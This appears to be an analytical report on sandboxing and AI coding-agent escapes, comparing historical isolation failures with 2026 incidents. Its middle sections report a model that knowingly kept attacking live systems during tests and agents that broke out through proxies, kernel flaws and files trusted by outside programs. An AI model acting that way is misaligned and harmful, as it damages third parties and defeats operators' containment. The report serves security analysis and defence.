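These projects ended for different reasons. Stinner thought that nobody could make pysandbox secure, and Simek said much the same about vm2 in 2023. Java's developers were at least as concerned about the work of maintaining a feature that few people used. Cohere's reasons for ending Terrarium are not public. The projects therefore can't all be counted as defeated by attackers, but they do show that an isolation mechanism can be withdrawn even after capable people have spent years repairing it.

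Language-level isolation has not failed everywhere. Browsers still run JavaScript from untrusted sites, though Chrome, for example, also puts an operating-system sandbox around the process that runs it. In October, The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two critical flaws in Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime that is still in use. Wasmtime's developers had repaired the flaws by then and kept the project going. A WebAssembly program shares much less with its host than a vm2 script does, so the developers have fewer connections to defend. That may be why repair looks more promising there, although two critical flaws at once are still a concern.

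The developers of language sandboxes could also give up because they could advise their users to isolate the whole runtime from outside. Users who take this advice move their untrusted code into the same older mechanisms that now confine agents. The maintainers of those mechanisms have fewer alternatives to recommend. Container users can move to virtual machines, but almost the only alternative to virtual machines is separate computers, which cost more and take longer to set up. Linux and hypervisor developers are therefore likely to keep repairing their code long after the maintainers of a language sandbox would have stopped.

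## Whether the historical cases predict anything

Developers withdrew three language sandboxes after repeated escapes but kept containers and virtual machines despite equally serious escapes. Any pattern in these outcomes might help an operator guess what will happen to the mechanisms that now isolate agents.

The simplest pattern would be that new uses cause flaws, so a mechanism designed for one kind of user breaks when a more hostile kind arrives. Ten cases allow a rough test of this. Where no good record shows when the new use began, the fourth column gives an early, well-documented break instead.

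| Mechanism | Built for | New use | From new use to first serious break | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chroot | Unclear in 1979; building BSD releases by 1982 | Confining guests and file-server users | Administrators already knew of a flaw when they debated this use in 1983 | Redesigned as the FreeBSD jail; left alone on Linux |
| seccomp | Strangers' calculations on rented computers | Confining web content in Chrome | Google was still planning this use when the 2009 flaw came out | Redesigned in 2012 and kept |
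| User namespaces | Limited root rights inside a container | Sandboxes that any ordinary program can set up | Less than six weeks | Restricted on Ubuntu from 2023 |
| Docker and runc | Packaging software | Running different customers' code on one machine | Start unclear; serious runc flaw in 2019 | Kept, with repairs |
| Virtual machines | Sharing an expensive computer | Studying malware and renting to strangers | Start unclear; several escapes by 2007 | Narrowed (Firecracker, 2018) and kept |
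| Speculative processors | Speed | Running strangers' code in the cloud | At least nine years | Kept, with repairs |
| Browser processes | Stopping web pages from installing malware | Keeping websites' data apart | Start unclear; Spectre in 2018 | Redesigned and kept |
| Java Security Manager | Hostile applets | None at first | Within months of release | Withdrawn (disabled in 2025) |
| pysandbox | Untrusted Python code | None | About three months after release | Withdrawn in 2013 |
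| vm2 | Untrusted JavaScript code | None | Start unclear; four critical flaws in spring 2023 | Withdrawn in 2023, revived in 2025 |

The last three mechanisms failed without being put to any new use. Sun expected hostile applets from the start, yet Wallach and Dean demonstrated several attacks in November 1995 (*Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser*). IEEE's *Java security not so hot?* (1996) reports two more flaws that the Princeton researchers circulated in February. If new uses were the main cause of flaws, mechanisms designed for the attackers they faced should have done better than the rest, but these three did worse.

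The other seven did acquire new uses, and all of them had serious flaws. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mechanism that never broke would probably not have been included in the table. Many of the flaws, including VENOM and Meltdown, were also older than the new use. A new use can't add mistakes to existing code, but it can change who looks for them, who can reach them and who is harmed by them.

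### Attention, exposure and expectations

The first possibility is that the flaw was always there and within reach, and people found it once they had a reason to look. Seccomp is a good example. In the 2009 message that Gutschke answered, Torvalds noted that the Linux distribution Fedora seemed to have seccomp enabled in its kernels, so the flawed code was probably on many machines, with hardly anyone testing it. Attention also explains why people found the flaws in virtual machines, pysandbox and vm2. It explains runc less well, because runc's mistakes, though real, mattered little to a company that ran only its own software in its containers.

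User namespaces, which let ordinary programs use kernel code once reserved for administrators, are the best evidence that exposure brings flaws to light. Part of the feature had been in the kernel since Linux 2.6.29, according to *[PATCH 2/4] clone.2*, and the first serious vulnerability report came within weeks of version 3.8 opening it to ordinary programs. This is almost a natural experiment, but version 3.8 also added new code with new mistakes. VulDB's *CVE-2013-1956* records one that Lutomirski published on March 27, 2013, a missing check that let local users get around limits on files. The flaw came from the way user namespaces interacted with chroot, so nobody could have found it in chroot alone.

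Java's exposure grew because its developers kept adding features, even though it wasn't put to a new use. Inside Java (2024) reports that by the end, over 1,000 methods (callable pieces of library code) needed permission checks and 1,200 had to raise their own privileges.

In the remaining cases, people's expectations changed. Chroot's best-known escape was standard behaviour, and the Linux manual described it. Edge regretted that the same manual page used the phrase "chroot jail", which encouraged people to expect a jail. Processors, too, had met their specification. Browser designers were at first satisfied if a hostile page could not install malware. Later, people also needed browsers to stop that page from reading their bank's data.

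The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If attention has revealed a mistake, the owner can patch it, and can also reduce exposure by closing off code that most programs don't need. If expectations have changed, there may be nothing to patch, so the owner has to redesign the mechanism or persuade people to stop relying on it.

### Familiarity and the honeymoon effect

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the role of attention in ordinary software. They collected 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and servers, and more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. For each release, they calculated a ratio:

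honeymoon ratio = (days from release to first public flaw) ÷ (days from first to second public flaw)

Clark and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 431 releases, or 62%, and call this the honeymoon effect. If flaws were found at a constant random rate, about half the releases would have a ratio above 1. If the easiest flaws were found first, as engineers usually expect of ordinary bugs, fewer than half would. The median ratio was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases, and the median wait for the first flaw was 110 days.

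They attribute the effect mainly to attackers' familiarity with the code. Of the first flaws found in a release, 77% also affected an earlier version. These flaws can't have been very easy to find, since they had survived at least one previous release. The ratio was also almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for flaws carried over from old code, as one would expect if attackers already knew the old code.

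However, Clark and colleagues infer this familiarity without measuring what attackers knew. They leave other possible causes to later work. The first flaw may teach people how to find similar ones, or its publication may lead more people to look for flaws. New releases also have few users at first, so attackers may be waiting for more targets. One old flaw can also be the first flaw of several releases, so the 700 observations are not independent. When Clark and colleagues took account of releases that were vulnerable from the first day to an already public flaw, the median ratio fell to 1.0, which means no honeymoon.

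*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) takes the study to mean that more popular software has its first flaw sooner. That may be true, but nearly all the products in the study were popular, and the study mainly compared old code with new.

The study somewhat weakens the case for choosing an older mechanism because it is well tried. Attackers have had years to study the same code, so putting it to a new use probably doesn't start a new honeymoon, the period before the first vulnerability is found. An agent that can read a large program in hours may also shorten the honeymoon of new mechanisms, but the study's data end in January 2008 and cannot confirm this.

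### What a quiet record is worth

A lack of reported flaws is more reassuring when people were more likely to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a mechanism has a serious flaw, and a year passes without any report of one. If people searched hard enough to have a 90% chance of finding such a flaw, the operator's estimate should fall to about 9%. If hardly anyone was looking, and the chance of finding it was only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 49%.

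Seccomp's quiet years before 2009 were much closer to the second situation. Java shows that a lull can mislead even when researchers are interested. The chronology in the book Securing Java lists a new security hole nearly every month from February to August 1997, then none until July 1998. Fifteen years later, Java was criminals' favourite target.

Software that has been heavily attacked can still have many flaws. The Linux kernel is among the most studied programs, yet OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single run in which AI agents confirmed 948 flaws that could let a local program gain higher privileges. According to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, the agents built a working exploit for each, at about $1,280 per flaw.

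*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for agents on the Mac, reports that most people who use coding agents do not run a sandbox. An attacker who can pick victims without a sandbox has little reason to break through one. A year without known escapes from laptop sandboxes would therefore be weak evidence that they are secure.

### The mechanisms that held

One objection to all ten cases is that people write about isolation mechanisms that failed in a new use, and rarely about those that worked. In the discussion under Corbet's 2009 article on seccomp, one reader called chroot combined with an unprivileged account the most successful sandbox. Another replied that this was true only if popularity counted as success. A third said the most successful was ordinary Unix user permissions, which rarely appear in accounts of sandboxes. A list of cases that started from mechanisms like these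 might be much less discouraging.

Two of the ten cases, seccomp and browser process isolation, did go fairly well. Browser process isolation is the more interesting one because its owners widened the threat model themselves. Around 2009, browsers began to run web pages in processes with few rights, but pages from different sites could share a process, and the browser relied on that process to keep their data apart. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google gave each site its own process in Chrome. Google's engineers had begun the work because of ordinary browser flaws, and then Spectre, which needed no flaw in the browser, made it urgent.

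Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code, and Chrome now needs 9 to 13% more memory. Chrome 67 turned it on for all sites on desktop computers, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. The document's threat model assumes that an attacker can already run code inside a page's process. Reis and colleagues still rely on the operating system to keep processes apart, and they exclude attacks on the kernel. Browser process isolation is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a new use ends in withdrawal. But Google had to move the boundary, which is consistent with the idea that old boundaries turn out too weak for new uses.

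To get a fair sample, researchers would start with a list of mechanisms drawn up before anyone looked at what happened to them, such as every isolation feature that shipped with the main operating systems in a given year. They would then record which features acquired new uses and which did not, and apply the same definition of a serious break to both groups. They would also need to know how hard people had tried to break each feature. Clark and colleagues had a much larger sample, but they left out software that was missing from the flaw databases, which may have excluded some of the products with the fewest reported flaws.

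Hacking contests come closer to recording effort. ZDI's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists a failed attempt on Codex alongside the successes. The contestant ran out of time, so the failure shows little about whether Codex would have withstood a longer attack. On the same day, another contestant had to combine four flaws to escape a Microsoft product's sandbox, which is work that a plain count of breaks would not record.

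### Which features foretell the outcome

*SideKernel* sorts mechanisms by whether their boundary lies in a shared kernel, in a language runtime or between separate kernels. These categories seem to predict withdrawal perfectly only if Chrome's site isolation is not counted as a language mechanism, so the pattern is not very reliable. The three historical mechanisms that were withdrawn are the three language sandboxes, and Terrarium, a newer language sandbox, was withdrawn too. *SideKernel* also classifies site isolation as a language mechanism, but Google redesigned and kept it. Reis and colleagues describe it, more accurately, as a boundary between operating-system processes.

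The match could also be luck. A feature that marked three of the ten cases at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of marking exactly the three that were withdrawn, but someone who tried forty unrelated features would have more than a one in four chance of finding a perfect match. The cases are not independent, since Google influenced several of them and Docker depends on both namespaces and seccomp.

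How soon a mechanism is first broken predicts very little about whether it will survive. User namespaces were broken within weeks and survived, while pysandbox went longer before its first break but was abandoned. A better guide is whether the owner can reduce what confined code can reach without making the mechanism useless. Amazon could drop the emulated floppy drive, but Stinner's repairs to pysandbox kept removing features that ordinary programs needed. It also matters whether a well-funded organization depends on the mechanism. Google relied on seccomp, but few developers relied on Java's Security Manager.

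These two features suggest that microVMs will stay in use for agents on servers, though continued use does not mean they are safe. Vercel calls them the standard way to run agents' code, so their owners have good reason to pay for repairs.

The forecast for laptop sandboxes is less certain. Agent makers need them, but a coding agent may run almost any program, so the sandboxes' owners can remove less. User namespaces are probably the closest precedent. Ubuntu restricted them, but its *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* acknowledges that the security company Qualys found ways around the restriction, and says Ubuntu's developers are working to strengthen it.

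## Whether the mechanism fails or what surrounds it

How long bubblewrap or Firecracker lasts matters less if agents mostly get out some other way, as the surroundings view has it. At first sight, the public cases from 2026 support that view. To compare these cases, suppose a company has a contractor work in a locked room of its office and does not want the contractor to wander about or take papers away.

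The isolation mechanism itself may fail, as when a kernel flaw lets a program ignore its limits. The mechanism may also be sound but configured incorrectly, for example if nobody turned it on. The sandbox may allow a network connection to a trusted address that forwards whatever it receives, so data travels further than anyone intended. Or a trusted program outside the sandbox may act on a file that the agent wrote, as if a person with authority had written it.

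One incident can involve several of these failures. The fairest rule is probably to count it under each one whose repair would have prevented it.

### Files that outside programs trust

On July 20, 2026, Pillar Security's researchers published the findings behind their warning about the files agents write (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*). They reported seven findings in Cursor, Codex and two of Google's coding agents, Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

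| Product | What went wrong | Kind of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The Seatbelt policy allowed everything it did not forbid | Configuration | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex | A list of safe commands went by a command's name and ignored its options | Configuration | OpenAI patched it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker's privileged background service | Outside program | Fixed |
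| Cursor | A Python extension ran a program that the agent had altered | Outside program | Fixed |
| Cursor | A Git extension acted on settings that the agent had written | Outside program | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a settings file in the project | Outside program | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Outside program | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

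Most of these flaws arise because developers' tools trust the files in a software project, a practice older than agents. Some of those files specify how to build, test and start the project. The tools run the commands in them because, until recently, a person had written the files and colleagues had often reviewed them. Now an agent may have written them, perhaps after reading text that an attacker planted in the project's documentation, but the tools still run the commands with the developer's permissions.

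Cohen and colleagues write that "in almost every case" the agent did not need to break the sandbox directly. The most likely exception is Antigravity's Seatbelt policy, but even there Seatbelt enforced the policy correctly. The mistake was in the policy itself, which allowed everything by default, so its designers had to anticipate every dangerous feature of macOS. So none of the seven is a flaw in Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a kernel. The Docker case could also count as bad configuration, since the agent makers could have blocked their agents from reaching the service.

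Google lowered the severity because it considered both flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw, and gives Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk with these agents. The reply is fairly convincing, since prompt injection is one of the main reasons to put an agent in a sandbox.

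Pillar sells software that watches for outside programs acting on agents' files, so it had a reason to look for this kind of failure. The patches and the bounty are good evidence that the flaws were real, but they don't show that this kind of failure is the most common.

An agent's own software can have a similar flaw. Rashidi confirmed two such flaws in Claude Code against the US government's vulnerability database. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the developer had agreed to trust the project. Until Anthropic fixed the other flaw in version 2.0.65, a malicious project could send out data, including the developer's Anthropic keys, before the developer had agreed to trust it.

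### Two disputes over Claude Cowork

Cowork runs its agent in a full virtual machine, which should make it one of the better-protected products. In July 2026, two companies published ways around Cowork's limits, and Anthropic did not accept either as a vulnerability in the usual sense.

The security company Armadin published the Windows case on July 1. A service that Anthropic installs on the host passes commands to the virtual machine, and it passed on some settings without checking them. An attacker could use this to run commands as root inside the virtual machine and switch off its network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin reported the problem to Anthropic on March 20. Anthropic answered four days later that the report did not qualify, because the attacker must already be running code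 on the host.

Anthropic has a point. The attacker in this case started outside and broke in. The "escape" went from an inner sandbox to the rest of the same virtual machine, and someone who can already run programs on the user's computer can usually read the user's files without Cowork's help. But Armadin also raised a reasonable worry, which concerns hiding more than escaping. Virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, and putting one on an office worker's computer gives an intruder a place where the company's security software detects very little.

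The Mac case, which Accomplish AI published on July 23, is more serious. The company's researchers connected only one folder to a new Cowork session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without asking for permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials on a Mac* explains that two weaknesses combined. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let the agent become root there, and Cowork had given that root user write access to the Mac's file system. The agent could therefore reach the user's login keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimates that about half a million people were running Cowork on their Macs in this way.

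This case did not require a flaw in Apple's hypervisor. If Cowork had shared only the folder the user chose, an agent that became root in the guest would have gained little on the Mac. If the guest's kernel had been up to date, the agent could not have used the kernel flaw to reach the shared file system. The case was therefore a failure of both mechanism and configuration. Techzine reports that Linux developers patched the kernel flaw in mid-June, so a user's exposure also depended on how soon that patch reached the guest.

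Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most people. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the issue as partially mitigated. People who still run Cowork locally have to protect themselves, for example by turning off user namespaces for ordinary programs in the guest.

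This response is harder to defend than the reply to Armadin. The agent started inside the sandbox and reached files that the user had never shared with it, which is an escape by almost any definition. The attacker also did not need prior access to the Mac.

### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic discovered in July that some of its cybersecurity tests had never been properly isolated. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into practice computers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Everyone involved had assumed that someone else had isolated it. Three of Anthropic's models then compromised real systems at three organizations.

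Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted it to check its records. In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organization. The earliest dated from April (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were live and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 noticed that it seemed to be on the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system's clock showed the year as 2026. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

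A model's own judgment is therefore a poor substitute for a missing boundary, though it may be improving. In September, Anthropic reported that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions much less often in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic still considers the rates concerning. The models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

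CyberScoop reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* adds that Anthropic had not yet contacted one of the three when it published its findings. If Anthropic had not searched its records, some of these incidents might never have become public.

Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not the failure rate of an isolation mechanism, or even of a configuration. Calculating such a rate would require knowing how many of the runs were online, and how many of those gave the model some reason to attack a real address.

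### Servers on the approved list

A sandbox that blocks most of the internet still has to let some traffic through, usually to a list of approved servers. The flaw that AIR reported in Vercel Sandbox in October shows how such a list can fail. A rogue agent could send data to an attacker's server through an approved server, even though the sandbox never contacted the attacker directly.

AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but told Smalley it could not rule this out, since the flaw seemed to have been there for a long time. AIR's Niv Hoffman said "everything looked fine" from the sandbox's side. Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. The flaw is probably hard to fix partly because the leak depends on how the approved servers behave, and Vercel does not run all of them. There was still no patch on October 13.

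AIR did not report a flaw in Firecracker, which Vercel Sandbox runs on. The Cowork leak that Anthropic described in May went through an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers, so it didn't depend on a flaw in Cowork's virtual machine either. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that leak in January, shortly after Cowork came out. According to Apostol, the bug was already in Anthropic's software, had not been fixed, and had spread to the new product. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access.

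In both cases the operator could not simply close the path, because Cowork needs Anthropic's servers to work and an agent that installs packages needs a server to get them from. A narrower rule can help, such as allowing uploads only to the user's own account, but someone has to foresee the abuse before writing the rule.

### Lists of forbidden commands

The test of 1,709 command lists that Rashidi cites gives an idea of how common weak rules are. A denylist, which names the commands an agent must never run, is easy to get wrong because whoever writes it may overlook a command similar to those it forbids.

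Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected denylists for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from public GitHub projects. They examined seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner. They called a list fragile for an operation if it blocked some commands that perform the operation but missed others. The share of fragile lists ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation.

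The ShellSieve tool asks a language model to suggest commands that would have the same effect as a forbidden one. It then runs each suggestion in a bubblewrap sandbox and checks whether the file changed or its contents appeared. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

Chen and Lin found two likely causes. People forget less popular commands, and they deliberately leave out commands with several uses because they need them for harmless work. Commands that could do more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the others. Most of the missed commands did what their short guides described, which counts against a third cause Chen and Lin had suspected, that some commands' abilities were too well hidden.

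Making the lists longer doesn't help much. To block file reading completely on an ordinary Linux system, the owner of a fragile list would have to add 217 commands on average. In its automatic mode, Anthropic's Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and it sends those commands to an AI model for approval. Chen and Lin found that even this list omitted a standard Linux tool that can run arbitrary code, and they told Anthropic.

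Of the 1,709 lists in the sample, 1,629 came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity, and only 11 from projects with at least 1,000. The most popular projects did best on four of the seven operations, but for each operation, at least 44.4% of their lists were still fragile. More importantly, a fragile list does not necessarily lead to an escape, because if the developer has also turned on a sandbox, bubblewrap or Seatbelt may still stop the command that the list missed. Weak rules are very common, but Chen and Lin's figures do not measure how often they lead to harm.

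### What happened at Pwn2Own

The Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May tested whole products. Its rules (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*) required contestants to attack a coding agent through something they controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, while the agent was doing a common task. Flaws that worked only after the user had switched off the agent's permission checks did not count. Misleading screens counted only if they concerned permission prompts.

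| Target | New flaws | Known flaws | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven attempts worked on stage and earned the contestants $205,000, according to ZDI's results. Attempts that used a known flaw earned less, but the fact that a flaw was known should not reassure users much. At least one flaw used against Claude Code still worked even though Anthropic already knew about it. Other flaws counted as known only because someone had used them earlier in the contest.

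According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*, ZDI gave few details of these flaws because the makers had 90 days to patch them before it disclosed them. The flaws are therefore hard to sort by kind. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who took part in some of the disclosures, traces the problems in all three products to two similar sources: common developer tools have gained powers that are dangerous when an agent uses them, and agents ask users to accept risks that the users may not be able to judge. This agrees with Pillar's findings.

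The Zero Day Initiative says the October contest in Ireland kept the same rules for coding agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* that contestants again broke into AI coding tools.

### Where people looked

The following count excludes the Pwn2Own flaws, whose causes are mostly unclear. It also excludes Armadin's report and the two older Claude Code flaws, because no confined agent escaped in those cases.

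| What failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Cowork on the Mac (the guest's kernel) |
| Configuration | Cowork on the Mac (the shared file system), Antigravity's Seatbelt policy, Codex's list of safe commands, Anthropic's online tests |
| Permitted network path | Cowork's leak in January, Vercel's network filter |
| Trusted program outside | Five of Pillar's seven findings |

Only one of these eleven cases involved a flaw in an older mechanism, and that case also required a bad configuration. However, someone who thinks the mechanisms themselves fail can object that the cases reflect what researchers chose to look for, and that researchers look where problems are easy to find.

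The objection is largely right, because including a few more incidents can change the comparison substantially. Counting Dinaburg's three virtual machine escapes and OpenAI's July incident, which involved a Linux flaw as well as a faulty proxy, could raise the number of mechanism failures from one to as many as five. That would match the number of failures involving outside programs, which all come from one company's research project.

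Pwn2Own gives some idea of what researchers left alone. The organizers offered $100,000 for an escape from Firecracker, but ZDI's schedule has no entries for it. Nobody entered against KVM or Microsoft's Hyper-V either, although the prize for Hyper-V was $250,000. These mechanisms did not survive an attack at the contest, because no one attacked them there. (Trend Micro says the organizers had more submissions than they could admit and had to choose, so the schedule may not show everything that researchers had ready.)

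Other contestants did break similar software. One team escaped from VMware's ESXi hypervisor and won $200,000. Three entries used new flaws in the kernel of Red Hat's Linux to gain higher privileges, and a fourth combined a new flaw with a known one. The top prize for a kernel flaw was $20,000, half as much as for Codex or Claude Code. The kernel attacks don't count as agent escapes, because the contestants started from an ordinary user's account. A seccomp filter or another part of an agent's sandbox might have blocked some of them, but kernel flaws were clearly not scarce.

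Chen and Lin spent about 1.5 cents per denylist, while OpenAI's agents needed about $1,280 for each working kernel exploit in November. The tasks are very different, but a researcher with a small budget will find more weak denylists than kernel flaws.

Some of the bias runs the other way, though. A leak through an approved server may leave no unusual traces, and Anthropic's online tests went unnoticed for months. Such failures are probably undercounted too, perhaps more than kernel escapes, which sometimes crash the machine.

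Attackers also have budgets, so an operator can learn a lot from the public cases about what to repair this month, even if researchers found them by looking in the easiest places. It makes sense to close the paths that cost an attacker almost nothing before the ones that cost $1,280. But the same cases are little help in predicting what will happen once those paths are closed or the price of a kernel exploit falls further.

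### Data that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a collection of incidents that lists every failure involved, including those that did not affect the outcome. Such a collection hardly exists. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, but could confirm only the total from its abstract. Rashidi left out a breakdown by cause that had appeared in a search summary because it was not in the abstract.

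Researchers would also need to know how often nothing went wrong. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs is a good start because it began with all the runs rather than the known incidents. If agent makers also recorded which isolation mechanism each run used, whether its settings were correct and which servers it could reach, they could compare failure rates between mechanisms. They would have to search records of ordinary use in the same way, since cybersecurity tests encourage models to attack things.

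Trials with equal effort would remove much of the bias in where people look for failures. An agent could attack a mechanism with every outside path closed, then spend the same amount of money and time attacking a product's settings, network rules and outside programs. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on a shared benchmark. Benchmarks that plant known weaknesses, such as SandboxEscapeBench, aren't enough by themselves because they don't measure how common those weaknesses are in real products. The trials would have to use products as people run them and report failed attempts too.

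Repairs to real products offer another test. Cursor's version 3.0.0 closed two of the paths that Pillar had found, and other makers are closing similar ones. If people keep attacking these products but rarely succeed after the repairs, that would support the view that the failures come from what surrounds the mechanism. If attackers instead turn to the kernel and succeed about as often as before, the older mechanisms looked reliable mainly because nobody had needed to break them.

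## Whether agents find flaws faster than owners can repair them

Kernel exploits are getting cheaper. When OpenAI's agents searched the Linux kernel in July 2026, each flaw they found and exploited cost about $3,100 in model fees. By October, a stronger model had cut this to about $1,280. Attackers and owners can both buy such searches, so who benefits depends on how fast agents find flaws and how soon fixes reach the machines that run agents.

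### Escaping from containers with known flaws

SandboxEscapeBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether an agent can escape a container with a deliberate weakness of a kind that security researchers had already documented. In each of its 18 tasks, the agent has to read a file outside the container. Four tasks concern Kubernetes, six concern the kernel, and eight concern runc, Docker and their settings. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and an agent that escapes the container is still inside that machine, so the test is fairly safe to run.

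An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them, and two more experts checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour, and many are configuration mistakes that developers make in practice.

Marchand and colleagues first gave each model five attempts at each task and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The largest models did well on the easy tasks. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, but neither succeeded at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

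Some low scores reflect a model's stopping early more than its lack of ability. GPT-5.2 scored 27% overall, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out. Someone who found a way to keep it working might have had better results.

The revised paper adds newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 of its 90 attempts, a success rate of about 84%. In each failure, the sandbox had stopped responding after the agent tried something destructive. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash ends the agent's work and may alert the operator. That seems right, although an operator who runs thousands of agents may mistake a crash for an ordinary fault.

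Marchand and colleagues contrast this result with 56% for Opus 4.5, released less than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The contrast overstates the progress. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the older ones, and in the first round success had risen steadily with the budget. The researchers did not rerun the older models with the larger budget, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from it. Also, the 56% is the share of attempts that succeeded (the paper's main results give 49%), while the 100% is the share of tasks solved at least once. Still, Mythos Preview solved all the tasks at levels 4 and 5, and Opus 4.5 had solved none of them.

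Because the researchers planted the weaknesses, the benchmark is most informative about systems that are missing a repair. In one experiment, telling Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for about doubled its success rate on the hard tasks, but the same hint helped GPT-5 very little once it had a reasonable budget. Publishing a flaw may therefore help some agents a lot before operators have installed the fix.

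In the Trail of Bits trial, an agent escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine, which suggests that agents can also escape when nobody has planted a weakness.

### Two boundaries at OpenAI

OpenAI's July incident involved real flaws in at least two boundaries. One was the package proxy, through which the agents reached Hugging Face. Another was the Linux kernel on a machine underneath the test environment, which agents took over on July 19.

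Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, reported on August 28 that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had added the kernel flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. CISA also added a flaw in JFrog software that OpenAI's agents had exploited. JFrog sells software for storing and distributing packages, so this was probably the flaw in the proxy.

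The kernel flaw was already public, so this was partly a case of patch delay. OpenAI has more money and more security engineers than nearly anyone else who runs agents, yet it ran a test of hacking skills on a vulnerable machine. CISA's catalogue, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first, would not have helped here. CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, and it listed this one up to 40 days later.

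### One search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI published its study of the Linux kernel on November 4. The agents in the study used the company's new model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

Scout agents first chose which code to examine. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that they selected 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel. Analyst agents then read this code and flagged anything suspicious. Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) reports that some agents then started virtual machines to check whether each flaw was real, that others tried to build an exploit that worked against the kernel's usual protections, and that the system drafted patches for people to review.

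| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that the agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws that gave an ordinary user root access | 948 |
| Root exploits that also worked in Google's test environment | 21 |

Most of these counts come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The agents also built 291 exploits that leak information. OpenAI tested the exploits on a standard Linux distribution without weakening it first.

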